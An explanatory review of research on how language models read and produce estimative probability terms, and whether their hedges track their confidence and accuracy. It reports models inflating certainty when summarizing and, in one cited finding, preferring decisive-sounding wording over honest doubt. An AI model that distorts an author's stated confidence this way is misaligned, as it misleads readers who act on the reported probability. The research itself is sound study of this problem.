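A calibrated model can still mislead if it writes "likely" for 80 percent and the reader takes the word to mean 65 percent. The reverse can happen when an assistant summarizes a report and misreads what the analyst meant by "unlikely". The better models now give most terms roughly the same numbers as people do, and their answers vary less than people's. They are much less reliable at keeping a term unchanged when they rewrite the sentence around it.

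### From a word to a number

Researchers test models much as they test human readers. They give a model a term, usually in a sentence, ask for a number, and compare the answer with human data. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) used an earlier version of the test, in which a model had to choose the term that matched a known probability over one that was at least 40 points off. In 2023, GPT-4 played a coordination game designed for people, with 23 phrases used in investment and medical advice. According to *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), its numbers differed from people's no more than people's differ from one another.

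Belem and colleagues asked 94 people in the United States and ten models the same questions. In a typical one, Maria believes it is "likely" that her boss has two pets, and the task is to say what probability Maria has in mind. Outside knowledge is of little use because nobody can look up the answer. Across 14 terms, GPT-4's average answers differed from the human averages by 4.6 points and Gemini's by 4.1, while a single person's answers typically differed by 8.9. Two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, were off by 20 points or more, and random answers would be off by about 25.

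The comparison with individual people favors the models somewhat, because each person saw each term only twice and an average of two answers is noisy. But seven of the ten models also beat the average person on a measure that scores each answer separately, by how many people gave the same answer.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal reached a less favorable conclusion in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), which was published in npj Complexity in 2026. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama 2 models and Baidu's ERNIE-4.0, which was trained mainly on Chinese text. They put 17 terms into sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked each model for the probability of the event. The human answers used for comparison came from an earlier survey of 123 people.

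In the 2024 version, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 terms and GPT-4 on 12. *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article by Ballon from the researchers' institute, gives 13 terms for the journal version. GPT-4's median matched the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". The medians were 10 points apart for "probable", "unlikely" and "little chance", and 15 apart for "likely". People rated "likely" at about 65 percent and GPT-4 rated it at about 80, according to Kejriwal (2026) in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*.

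On ODNI's scale, the people's figure of 65 percent is near the middle of "likely" and GPT-4's figure of 80 percent is at the top. If GPT-4 read an American report this way, it would take every "likely" as the highest probability the analyst could have meant. On NATO's scale, where "likely" runs from 60 to 90 percent, GPT-4's figure is closer to the middle than the people's.

Tang and colleagues also translated the short sentences into Chinese. For most terms this made little difference to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but "highly likely" changed by 10 points in both models, and "we doubt" changed by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which would reverse the meaning of the sentence, so the translation may explain the large changes for "we doubt". ERNIE-4.0, prompted in Chinese, differed significantly from the survey respondents on 12 terms,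 and "we doubt" again had the largest gap, at 40 points.

The effect of gender is less clear. Kejriwal reports that answers often became more rigid when "he" changed to "she", but the 2024 version showed almost no difference between the two pronouns, and Ballon attributes the rigidity to the presence of either one. The rigidity may instead come from the topics. In the 2024 version, the sentences with "he" or "she" were all about habits, such as taking the bus to work or baking birthday cakes, while the neutral ones ranged from film festivals to a military airfield. A model would probably give more uniform answers about ten similar habits whatever the pronoun.

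*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) is the widest comparison. It tested 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 terms, and asked each model about each term ten times. The human benchmark was Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 synthesis of 20 studies. The prompt presented each term without a surrounding sentence. It also explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials.

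On average, the models ranked the terms in the same order as people did and gave almost the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other terms higher probabilities than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent among the models and 37 percent among people. The models' estimates also varied most for this word. People's estimates do too, with some people taking it to mean nearly zero and others nearly 50 percent. This variation supports Kent's decision to keep the word off his scale.

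Comparing pairs of opposites gives the size of the upward shift for the other words. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact complements, their numbers would add up to 100. People's numbers add up to well under 100, and the models' total is closer to 100 but still below it.

| Pair | People's total | Models' total | Average upward shift per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |
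| improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
| unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |

A shift of 5.4 points adds about 0.003 to a Brier score, less than the 0.005 added on average when a reader takes "likely" to mean the midpoint of its range. Petridis and colleagues suspect that the shift is larger for negative terms, which would make "side effects are unlikely" sound more reassuring than the model's probability justifies. But the difference between negative and positive terms averaged only 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9, and its statistical significance was borderline.

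Asking the models to explain their answers usually made each one more consistent, but it didn't remove the upward shift. It also led to strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50 percent, and once 90 percent. Another small model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 percent because it was estimating how likely anyone was to type the words in the prompt.

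### Why the two larger studies disagree

Petridis and colleagues describe the models' agreement with people as surprisingly close, while Tang and colleagues conclude that much of the alignment is still missing. The conclusions differ partly because most of the 19 models Petridis and colleagues tested are newer. However, newer models do not always agree more closely with people, since GPT-3.5 came closer than GPT-4 in the earlier study by Tang and colleagues.

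The two teams also judged agreement differently. Tang's team counted the terms on which a model differed significantly from people, including "probable" for GPT-3.5, where the gap was only 5 points. Petridis's team looked mainly at whether the terms came in the right order and near the human averages. Three of their 11 terms were "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", which are hard to get wrong. Petridis's team also found a statistically significant difference from people, the upward shift.

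Their human benchmarks also differed. One was a single survey. The other pooled studies that are now more than 35 years old, so a small change since then in how people use the words could look like an error by the models.

The prompts probably mattered more. Tang's prompt requested the model's own estimate of how likely the event was. One of the sentences was about a museum getting crowded on weekends, and a model might reasonably use information about museums to give a higher number than the word alone would justify. A longer sentence was about whether the moon landing was a hoax, where a low number would be correct whatever the term. Petridis's prompt described no event, so the model could base its number only on the word.

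GPT-4 did badly on Tang's count, yet in Belem and colleagues' experiment it was closer to the average person than most people were. Both results can be true, because a difference can be statistically clear and still be smaller than the usual difference between two readers. For a reporting system, the size of the difference matters more than whether it is statistically clear. A difference of 5 to 15 points is worth correcting, although human readers would still differ from one another.

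### From a number to a word

An assistant that reports its own confidence usually has to turn a number into a word. Tang and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-4 twenty measurements and asking it to complete a sentence about the next one. In one question, 12 of 20 heights were below 99, and GPT-4 had to choose whether the next was "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" below 99. The researchers had defined "maybe" as 41 to 61 percent, so they counted it as correct for the observed share of 60 percent. They didn't show GPT-4 the definitions.

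The researchers also checked whether GPT-4's choices were consistent. If a height below 99 is "likely", for example, a height above 99 should be "unlikely". GPT-4 did better than random guessing on all four measures but was far from perfect on most. It scored almost perfectly on whether its terms moved in the right direction as the interval changed, but only because it often repeated the same term and the measure allowed ties. Telling it to calculate the probability first helped it match the observed share but did not significantly improve the other scores.

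The marking was harsh near the boundaries. One more height below 99 would have raised the share to 65 percent and made "likely" the correct answer. With only twenty measurements, the observed share can easily differ from the true probability by 10 percentage points.

Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word, then gave the word back in a separate query and asked for a number. They did this 150 times with each model. If 70 became "likely" and "likely" became 75, the error was 5 points.

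Interpreting the errors requires baselines. Two unrelated random numbers from 0 to 100 differ by 33 points on average, but a model that ignored the question and always answered 50 would have an average error of only 25, so 25 is the better standard. A model that returns only k different numbers can't avoid some error. The best it can do is divide the scale into k equal parts and answer with the middle of each. The average distance from the middle is a quarter of a part's width, so the lowest possible error is 25/k.

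| Model | Different numbers returned (k) | Lowest possible error (25/k) | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models did worse than always answering 50 would have. Mistral 7B's results were indistinguishable from chance. Model size seems to matter a good deal, so a developer who switches to a smaller model to save money should repeat the test.

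By the same arithmetic, someone who knew ODNI's seven terms perfectly and always answered with the midpoint of the term's range would have an average error of 4.7 points for numbers spread evenly from 1 to 99. GPT-5.5 did about as well with words of its own choosing. But in the round trip, the same model chose the words and converted them back to numbers. A model that always wrote "likely" for 30 percent and always read it as 30 percent would have no error on that number, but it would mislead human readers.

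### Keeping to a supplied list

With an official scale, a model has to use terms that someone else chose. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested something close to this with seven terms like those of the climate panel, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They gave each of nine models 100 simulated estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer, and told it to choose one of the terms, without giving the terms' probability ranges.

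GPT-5.4 did well. It always chose the same term for the same estimate, and its terms almost always rose with the probability. The estimates were on average 8 points from the midpoint of the published range for the term it chose. Some of that distance was unavoidable because the researchers used ten levels of probability and only seven terms. Most of the other models were 24 to 41 points off. Several of these were small open models, so the result is a reason to be wary of small models more than of the best ones.

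All nine models tended to choose terms that were too strong for the probability, though GPT-5.4 was off by only about 1 point. Petridis's results would suggest the opposite, because a model that assigns "likely" a higher number than people do should need a higher probability before it uses the word. The two studies tested mostly different models, but the conflict is a reason to test a model in the direction it will be used, whether that is turning probabilities into words or words into probabilities.

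The models also had to say how uncertain the estimate was, using a second list that ran from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". They did much worse at this. Even GPT-5.4 chose middling terms such as "somewhat certain" almost regardless of how much the simulated estimates varied. Stating the relevant figures in the prompt didn't help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than working out the statistics.

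None of these experiments tested whether a model keeps to an agency's table when given the table with its numbers. That would be an easier task than Cerda-Mardini's, since the model could look up the answer, but it would still have to deal with shared endpoints and the gaps in the British scale. A review of AI in open-source intelligence, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), found no paper showing that a model fully met a professional standard for finished reports, where the standard includes calibrated confidence levels and traceable sources.

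When the system already has a number, a program can look up the matching word, so the model doesn't need to choose it. Developers can also train the model to match its words to its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedges to levels of model confidence using a fixed table drawn from a meta-analysis of how people understand 35 expressions. Neither method helps when the term comes from someone else's report.

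### When the model disagrees with the author

Belem and colleagues repeated their experiment with statements known to be true or false, such as that the capital of Peru is Lima. They still asked what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement shouldn't have mattered. But the six best models gave the same term a number 7 points lower, on average, when the statement was false. People showed a much smaller difference. The models' gap was almost 50 points for "possible", which is another reason to avoid the word. With 400 further statements, nine of the ten models showed a gap of about 6 to 17 points.

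Human readers make a similar mistake when they adjust an author's "likely" for how common such events are. This mistake could be especially harmful in intelligence work, where the most valuable reports often contradict what everyone believes. If an analyst writes that a stable government will "likely" fall, a model trained on years of articles about its stability may read the word as a lower probability than the analyst intended. The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in current ones.

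Whether a claim is true may affect how a language model summarizes someone else's confidence in it. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something was "probable". For the claim that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote a headline saying that scientists "conclude" it. For the false claim that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, it wrote only that the study "suggests" a "possible" link. A summary should report how sure the author was, even though many people would prefer the weaker headline for the false claim. The assistant can add separately that the author is wrong.

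### What happens to "unlikely" in a summary

Later work suggests that models often change the certainty of a text, and for reasons other than disagreement. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers. Depending on the model, 38 to 64 percent of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. In 500 whole abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims, increasing it 3 to 11 times as often as they reduced it. The researchers found no meaningful link between these changes and whether the model believed the claim. They suggest that models may have picked up the confident style of science journalism, or that training may have rewarded decisive answers.

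The researchers used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge which text sounded more certain. People often disagree about this, but for single sentences the model's judgments matched the human consensus better than the average person's did. The researchers have not checked its judgments as thoroughly on whole documents.

Results for medical text are more mixed. In full radiology reports, the same five models changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 percent of the statements. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) found far more distortion when three models summarized 1,200 hospital documents for other clinicians or rewrote them for patients. The models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time unless the prompt told them to preserve it. They turned about two in five of the marked expressions into definite statements.

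The two studies' results probably differ partly because they counted different things. The first counted every statement that could be matched, including plain ones with little uncertainty to lose, while Du and colleagues counted only expressions from a prepared list. They also labeled these automatically, and two reviewers who checked the labels found about 82 percent correct, so some of the apparent failures may be labeling errors. Their way of counting is still more relevant for someone who wants to know whether a summary will keep a word like "unlikely".

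Suppose an American intelligence report says, "It is unlikely that the militia will attack the port before June," and the analyst puts the probability at 40 percent. An AI assistant paraphrases this as "The militia is not expected to attack the port before June," which sounds fair but drops the official term "unlikely." A shipping company has $1 million of cargo in the port, would lose all of it in an attack, and can move it for $300,000.

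| What the company sees | Probability it assumes | Expected loss if the cargo stays | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| the analyst's figure | 40% | $400,000 | move |
| "unlikely", taken at ODNI's midpoint | 32.5% | $325,000 | move |
| "not expected to attack" | perhaps 10% | $100,000 | stay |

Relying on the summary, the company leaves the cargo where it is, which costs $100,000 more on average than moving it. Rounding 40 percent to the midpoint of "unlikely" gives a squared error of 0.0056, while the summary's 10 percent gives 0.09, 16 times as large. For a negative term, more certainty means a probability closer to zero, so the usual tendency to overstate certainty makes a threat seem less likely.

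The assistant could also err in the other direction by writing that the militia "could attack the port before June". That statement is true at almost any probability, and it directs attention to the attack happening. Ballon gives a similar example, in which an assistant rewrites a doctor's note that serious side effects from a vaccine are "unlikely" and adds a warning about "a meaningful risk". The doctor meant to reassure the patient, but the patient then hesitates to get the vaccine.

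Repeated rewriting can distort the stated certainty further, which is a concern when one office summarizes another's summary. In the 2026 experiments, models paraphrased their own paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology findings after one round and 40 percent after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round.

Telling the model to be careful helps only partly. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 51 to 40 percent. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but individual sentences were still often wrong.

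A safer method is to treat the term as a quotation. The assistant would copy "unlikely" and add the range from the report's own scale, giving "unlikely (20 to 45 percent)" for an American report and "unlikely (about 25 to 35 percent)" for a British one. A program could then check that every estimative term in the summary matches the one attached to the same claim in the source. It would catch "not expected to attack" because the official term is missing, even though the sentence reads well.

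## Whether a model's confidence language tracks its accuracy

Even if a model uses "likely" to mean about 70 percent and its reader interprets it that way, the word is useful only if about 70 percent of the answers it labels are right. If far fewer are right, either the model's internal confidence is too high or its words don't match that confidence. These problems need different fixes, but the reader can't tell from the label which one occurred.

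### Two faults behind the same label

Suppose two assistants each label 100 answers "likely", and only 45 of each assistant's answers are correct. A developer then measures the assistants' internal confidence in those answers by running every question many times.

Assistant D:

| Internal confidence | Answers labeled "likely" | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 | 25 |
| 65% | 50 | 20 |
| average 70% | 100 | 45 |

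Assistant E:

| Internal confidence | Answers labeled "likely" | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 |
| average 45% | 100 | 45 |

D's words fairly reflect its internal confidence, since 65 and 75 percent are both "likely" on ODNI's scale, but that confidence is 25 points too high. E's internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, but E also writes "likely" when that confidence is only 30 percent.

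A program could choose a term from the measured confidence instead of using the assistants' own wording. This would fix E, because half of its answers would become "unlikely". It would change nothing for D, which needs a correction learned from past mistakes. A reader who takes "likely" as 67.5 percent gets a Brier score of 0.298 with either assistant. Using the internal numbers instead would improve the score to 0.225 with E but worsen it to 0.308 with D.

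Researchers call the match between a model's words and its internal confidence faithfulness. D is faithful but badly calibrated. Unfaithful wording can also offset poor calibration. If a model's internal confidence is 95 percent but it is right 70 percent of the time, "almost certain" is the faithful term, but "likely" is more accurate. Faithfulness therefore has little value to a reader in itself, but it matters because internal confidence is often the only signal available for an answer nobody has checked. If the words follow that signal, a developer can correct them by correcting the signal.

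### Whether hedges match internal confidence

Most work on this question builds on a measure from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They put factual questions to five Gemini and GPT models and sampled 20 further answers to each question. Internal confidence was the share of these that didn't contradict the original answer. Another model then read the original answer and estimated its decisiveness, meaning the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. For an answer with one claim,

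faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If "I think it was 1961" sounds like 75 percent confidence and 12 of the 20 samples agree with it, faithfulness is 1 − |0.75 − 0.60|, or 0.85. The overall score is an average that gives every level of internal confidence equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5.

Without special instructions, the models never hedged, even when their answers varied a good deal between samples, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain helped a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and works, but 18 of the 20 results with these instructions were below 0.60.

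Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. The researchers then tried prompts that told the model it was very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. On the obscure questions, this raised GPT-4o mini from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B from 0.53 to as much as 0.74. Most of the gain came from the examples of hedges, which raised both models to about 0.69 even when the prompt didn't tell them they were good at sensing uncertainty.

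A model can get scores like these without distinguishing between any two answers. Suppose it adds "it's a toss-up" to every answer, so that its decisiveness is always 0.5. If all levels of internal confidence count equally, its average distance from internal confidence is 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Writing "likely" every time would score 0.71 if readers took it as 70 percent. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore mean only that a model hedges more, not necessarily in the right places. Liu and colleagues also compared average decisiveness with average internal confidence across datasets and found no statistically significant correlation for 14 of the 16 models.

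Low scores on this measure can also be misleading. *MetaFaith* reports that two methods meant to align confidence with accuracy reduced faithfulness to between 0.10 and 0.29, while a simpler method, temperature scaling, changed it only slightly. But if answers occur at every level of confidence, even the worst choice of words scores about 0.25. Some of the lowest scores must therefore come from levels with no answers, so the harm may be smaller than it appears. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, point out that the old measure depends on how researchers treat such gaps, and they use a revised one that covers only the range of confidence a model shows.

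Models may hedge badly partly because factors other than confidence influence their wording. A short review by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cites a 2025 finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models favor sounding helpful and decisive over expressing doubt. It also cites Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. An official or a patient would most want the probability in those situations.

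### How far "likely" keeps its meaning across tasks

A model could use hedges oddly and still use them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was about 90 percent, a program could learn the code and translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. An uncertainty marker is any hedging word or phrase, including estimative terms such as "likely" and looser ones such as "I think". Its marker internal confidence is the model's average internal confidence over all the sentences in which it uses that marker on a given dataset:

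marker internal confidence = (1/S) × Σ cᵢ

Here S is the number of sentences containing the marker, and cᵢ is the model's internal confidence in sentence i, estimated from 20 further samples. The researchers also treated the absence of any hedge as a marker.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) uses a different definition, scoring each marker by the share of answers containing it that are correct. A developer needs both this accuracy figure and the marker internal confidence. Assistant D's "likely" has a marker internal confidence of 70 percent but an accuracy of 45 percent, so its internal confidence is too high. For Assistant E, both figures are 45 percent, so the problem is its choice of word.

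Liu and Cohan's seven measures of stability, with the range of results across the 13 models, are as follows.

| Measure | What it compares | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Error within a dataset | a marker's average and the model's confidence in individual new sentences | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Error across datasets | the same, with the marker's average taken from a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation across datasets | standard deviation of one marker's averages, divided by their mean | 0.11 to 0.40 |
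| Spread within a dataset | standard deviation of different markers' averages, divided by their mean | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Rank correlation | the order of the markers on one dataset and on another | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation with accuracy | a marker's average and the model's accuracy, across datasets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation with faithfulness | a marker's average and the model's faithfulness, across datasets | −0.66 to 0.68 |

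Confidence markers keep their meaning fairly well within a dataset but much less well across datasets. GPT-5's average error rises from 11 points within a dataset to 26 across datasets, which is no better than the error of GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family.

| Dataset | Internal confidence behind "likely" | ODNI's term for that number | Internal confidence behind "possibly" |
|---|---|---|---|
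| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 57% | likely | 50% |
| PopQA (obscure people and works) | 63% | likely | 50% |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 66% | likely | 24% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 88% | very likely | 84% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 96% | almost certain | 86% |

When this model writes "possibly" about school science, it is far more confident than when it writes "likely" about a difficult fact, probably because its answers to easy questions hardly vary, whichever hedge it uses. The hedge then reflects the difficulty of the subject as much as the model's doubt about the particular answer. Most readers don't know how well the model does on a given subject, so they can't tell how much confidence the hedge expresses.

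The order of the markers seems more stable, with rank correlations of 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. But excluding unhedged sentences lowers these to 0.33 and 0.27, and lowers Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.76 to 0.03. For most of the models, whether a sentence is hedged is more informative than which hedge it uses.

Good results on some of these measures can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors, 8 points within a dataset and 12 across datasets, but its markers barely differ from one another. If they averaged 85 percent, a spread of 0.08 would be a standard deviation of about 7 points. Markers that all mean nearly the same thing can easily stay stable, much as Assistant B was perfectly calibrated by answering 60 percent every time.

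Liu and Cohan also tried a *MetaFaith*-style prompt on four models, and it reduced the spread between markers in all of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. This supports the suspicion that such prompts make models hedge more without making them more selective.

The models in this study were told to hedge and gave short answers, mostly with extended reasoning switched off. They could hedge differently in ordinary conversation, though there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more consistent.

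### Calibration of recent commercial models

The commercial models that Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* show both faults. They gave each model a *MetaFaith* prompt and questions from ten datasets. The table adds a baseline, the Brier score from stating the model's overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer. At 78 percent accuracy, this is 0.78 × 0.22, or 0.17.

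| Model | Accuracy | Brier score of internal confidence | Brier score of one fixed number | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

Internal confidence beats the fixed number by 0.02 to 0.04, so it contains only limited information about which answers are wrong. The words do worse. The faithfulness scores use the revised measure, on which a model that always expressed the middle of its own range would score at least 0.75, and none of the three reaches that score.

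Gemini 3.1 Pro was often wrong when it stated 100 percent confidence in Dai and Wang's experiment, so asking for a number doesn't avoid the problem. Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, and they may well be better calibrated, but higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration.

### Asking for a number

The simplest way to get a calibrated term is to ask the model for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, then have a program look up the matching term in a fixed table. This takes one query and no training.

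Liu, Caciularu and colleagues found that converting probabilities into hedges from a list barely changed faithfulness. They trained two small models to attach a probability to each sentence, then had another model rewrite the sentences using the hedges listed for those probabilities. Faithfulness fell from 0.84 to 0.82 for one model and stayed at 0.83 for the other.

Using a table to convert a model's confidence numbers into standard terms makes the terms consistent, which would help Assistant E, but it can't correct an overconfident number. According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, a 2023 study of models that explained their reasoning found an average stated confidence of 94 percent, regardless of the quality of the explanation. A table turns all such numbers into "very likely" or "almost certain".

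### Sampling and counting

A developer can instead run the question 20 times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and look up the probability term that matches the largest group's share of the answers.

This takes about 20 times as much computation as a single answer, plus the work of comparing the answers, which researchers usually do with another model. The estimate is also noisy. If the true share is 70 percent, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 10 points. It will fall outside ODNI's range for "likely" about 15 percent of the time, so the same question can get a different term when the sampling is repeated. With ten answers, the standard deviation is about 14 points. *MetaFaith* notes that ten are often enough in similar work and that more than 20 add little.

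More samples can't help when a model repeats the same mistake. If it has learned a false date, all 20 answers may give that date, and the agreement rate will be 100 percent.

The benefit of counting depends on the model. For the three commercial models in the table, counting was modestly better than using a fixed number. For Llama 3.1 8B, internal confidence had a Brier score of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 percent every time. Printing terms straight from that model's counts would have misled readers.

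### Correcting with past answers

The remedy for Assistant D is to check a set of past answers and learn how far the internal confidence was off. A common method, Platt scaling, works on log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of corrected probability = w × log-odds of internal confidence + b

The developer chooses the w and b that best fit the checked answers. For D, a w of 0.85 and a b of −0.93 turn 75 percent into 50 and 65 percent into 40, which matches its record. Mandel and Barnes's correction for the underconfident Canadian forecasts is the same formula with b set to zero and a w above 1. Correcting an overconfident system usually takes a w below 1, a negative b or both. A count of 20 out of 20 has infinite log-odds, so the program has to cap it first.

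In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) combined this correction with rewriting. Their system estimates confidence, corrects it, looks up the five hedges that best match the corrected value, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. They fitted the correction on 30 percent of each of three datasets and tested it on the rest, with five open models. Three small language models, used in place of human readers, judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded.

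When the system started from sampled answers, the gap between how confident the wording sounded and how often the answers were right shrank by 45 to 59 percent, depending on the dataset. When it started from how confident the original wording sounded, the gap shrank by 38 to 43 percent. That version doesn't need repeated sampling in principle, so it may suit a low-budget product better. The wording followed the corrected probability less closely when the researchers gave the rewriting model that probability and let it choose its own hedges instead of using the lookup.

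Besides the sampling, the method needs answers marked right or wrong. It also depends on three models that stand in for human readers. Yeh and colleagues checked the models against human ratings, but the models' ratings may agree with one another more than those of three officials would.

### Training the model

The most thorough approach is to change the model itself. Ordinary training that rewards right answers doesn't encourage a model to state its confidence honestly, because the stated number doesn't affect the reward. Training can encourage this by subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward. A wrong answer then loses 0.90 if stated at 95 percent confidence and 0.25 if stated at 50 percent.

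Band, Li, Ma and Hashimoto extended the idea from single answers to whole passages in *Linguistic calibration of long-form generations* (2024). Their model writes a passage that includes statements of confidence, and a simulated reader uses it to give probabilities for the answers to related questions. A proper scoring rule grades those probabilities, and the grade is the model's reward. This is the right thing to reward, since the model gains only if its words lead the reader to good probabilities. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 more directly include the Brier score or a similar measure in the reward. Turtel and colleagues took this approach in training on news questions, and at best cut the calibration gap by more than half.

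Other methods train models for faithfulness. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* adds hedges to a model's own sampled answers, then trains the model on these hedged answers. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training strengthens the better ones. Their model writes a probability after every sentence. An answer gets a higher reward if these probabilities are close to the sampled internal confidence, and also if it is correct, is calibrated against the truth and follows the format.

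Their new element is a second prediction, in which the model estimates what share of its own probabilities will turn out to be close. Training then gives extra weight to faithful answers for which this estimate was good:

extra weight = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If three of four probabilities are close, the actual share is 0.75. A model that predicted 0.75 gets an extra weight of 1, and one that predicted 0.25 gets 0.75. When an answer's faithfulness is above average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by one plus the extra weight.

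The table compares the methods on two open models of the same size. The Brier scores are for internal confidence.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 51% | 0.29 |
| Training on hedged samples | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
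| Reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| The same with self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Reinforcement learning with self-assessment is the only method that exceeds 0.75 on both models. This result is the best evidence so far that a model's stated confidence can follow its internal confidence answer by answer. The method also kept or improved accuracy, whereas training on hedged samples lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17 points.

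As Llama became more faithful, however, the internal confidence it reported became less accurate. The most faithful version had a Brier score of 0.26, worse than the 0.20 for the version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Neither column measures the gap between the words and the truth, which is what a reader cares about, so it isn't clear which version of Llama would be the better adviser.

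Training requires access to the model's weights, which users of commercial systems don't have. It took only 2,000 questions here, after a preliminary round to teach the format, but each question required repeated sampling. Because the probabilities and the hedges are produced in separate steps, a developer can change the vocabulary later without retraining. An agency could switch from the American scale to the British one by replacing the table.

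### Questions unlike the training data

A correction fitted on one kind of question may be wrong for another. Yeh and colleagues tested this by fitting a correction on each of their three datasets and applying it to the other two. Starting from sampled answers, these corrections shrank the calibration gap by an average of 44 percent, compared with 51 percent when the correction was fitted and applied on the same dataset. Individual results ranged from 30 to 62 percent. In some cases, a correction from another dataset did better than the dataset's own, because it came from questions on which the models were more consistently overconfident. Applying a correction to a different dataset works only if the errors have the same direction, since a correction learned from an overconfident record would make an underconfident system worse.

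Training can fail more abruptly when the type of question changes. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained Qwen only on questions about obscure people and works. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored 0.75 for faithfulness on that dataset and 0.20 on one about spotting false answers. With self-assessment, the scores were 0.85 and 0.82. Training on three other datasets instead gave average scores of 0.80 or 0.81, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a lucky choice of questions. But all of these questions had known answers, and an assessment of a foreign government's intentions differs from them more than they differ from one another.

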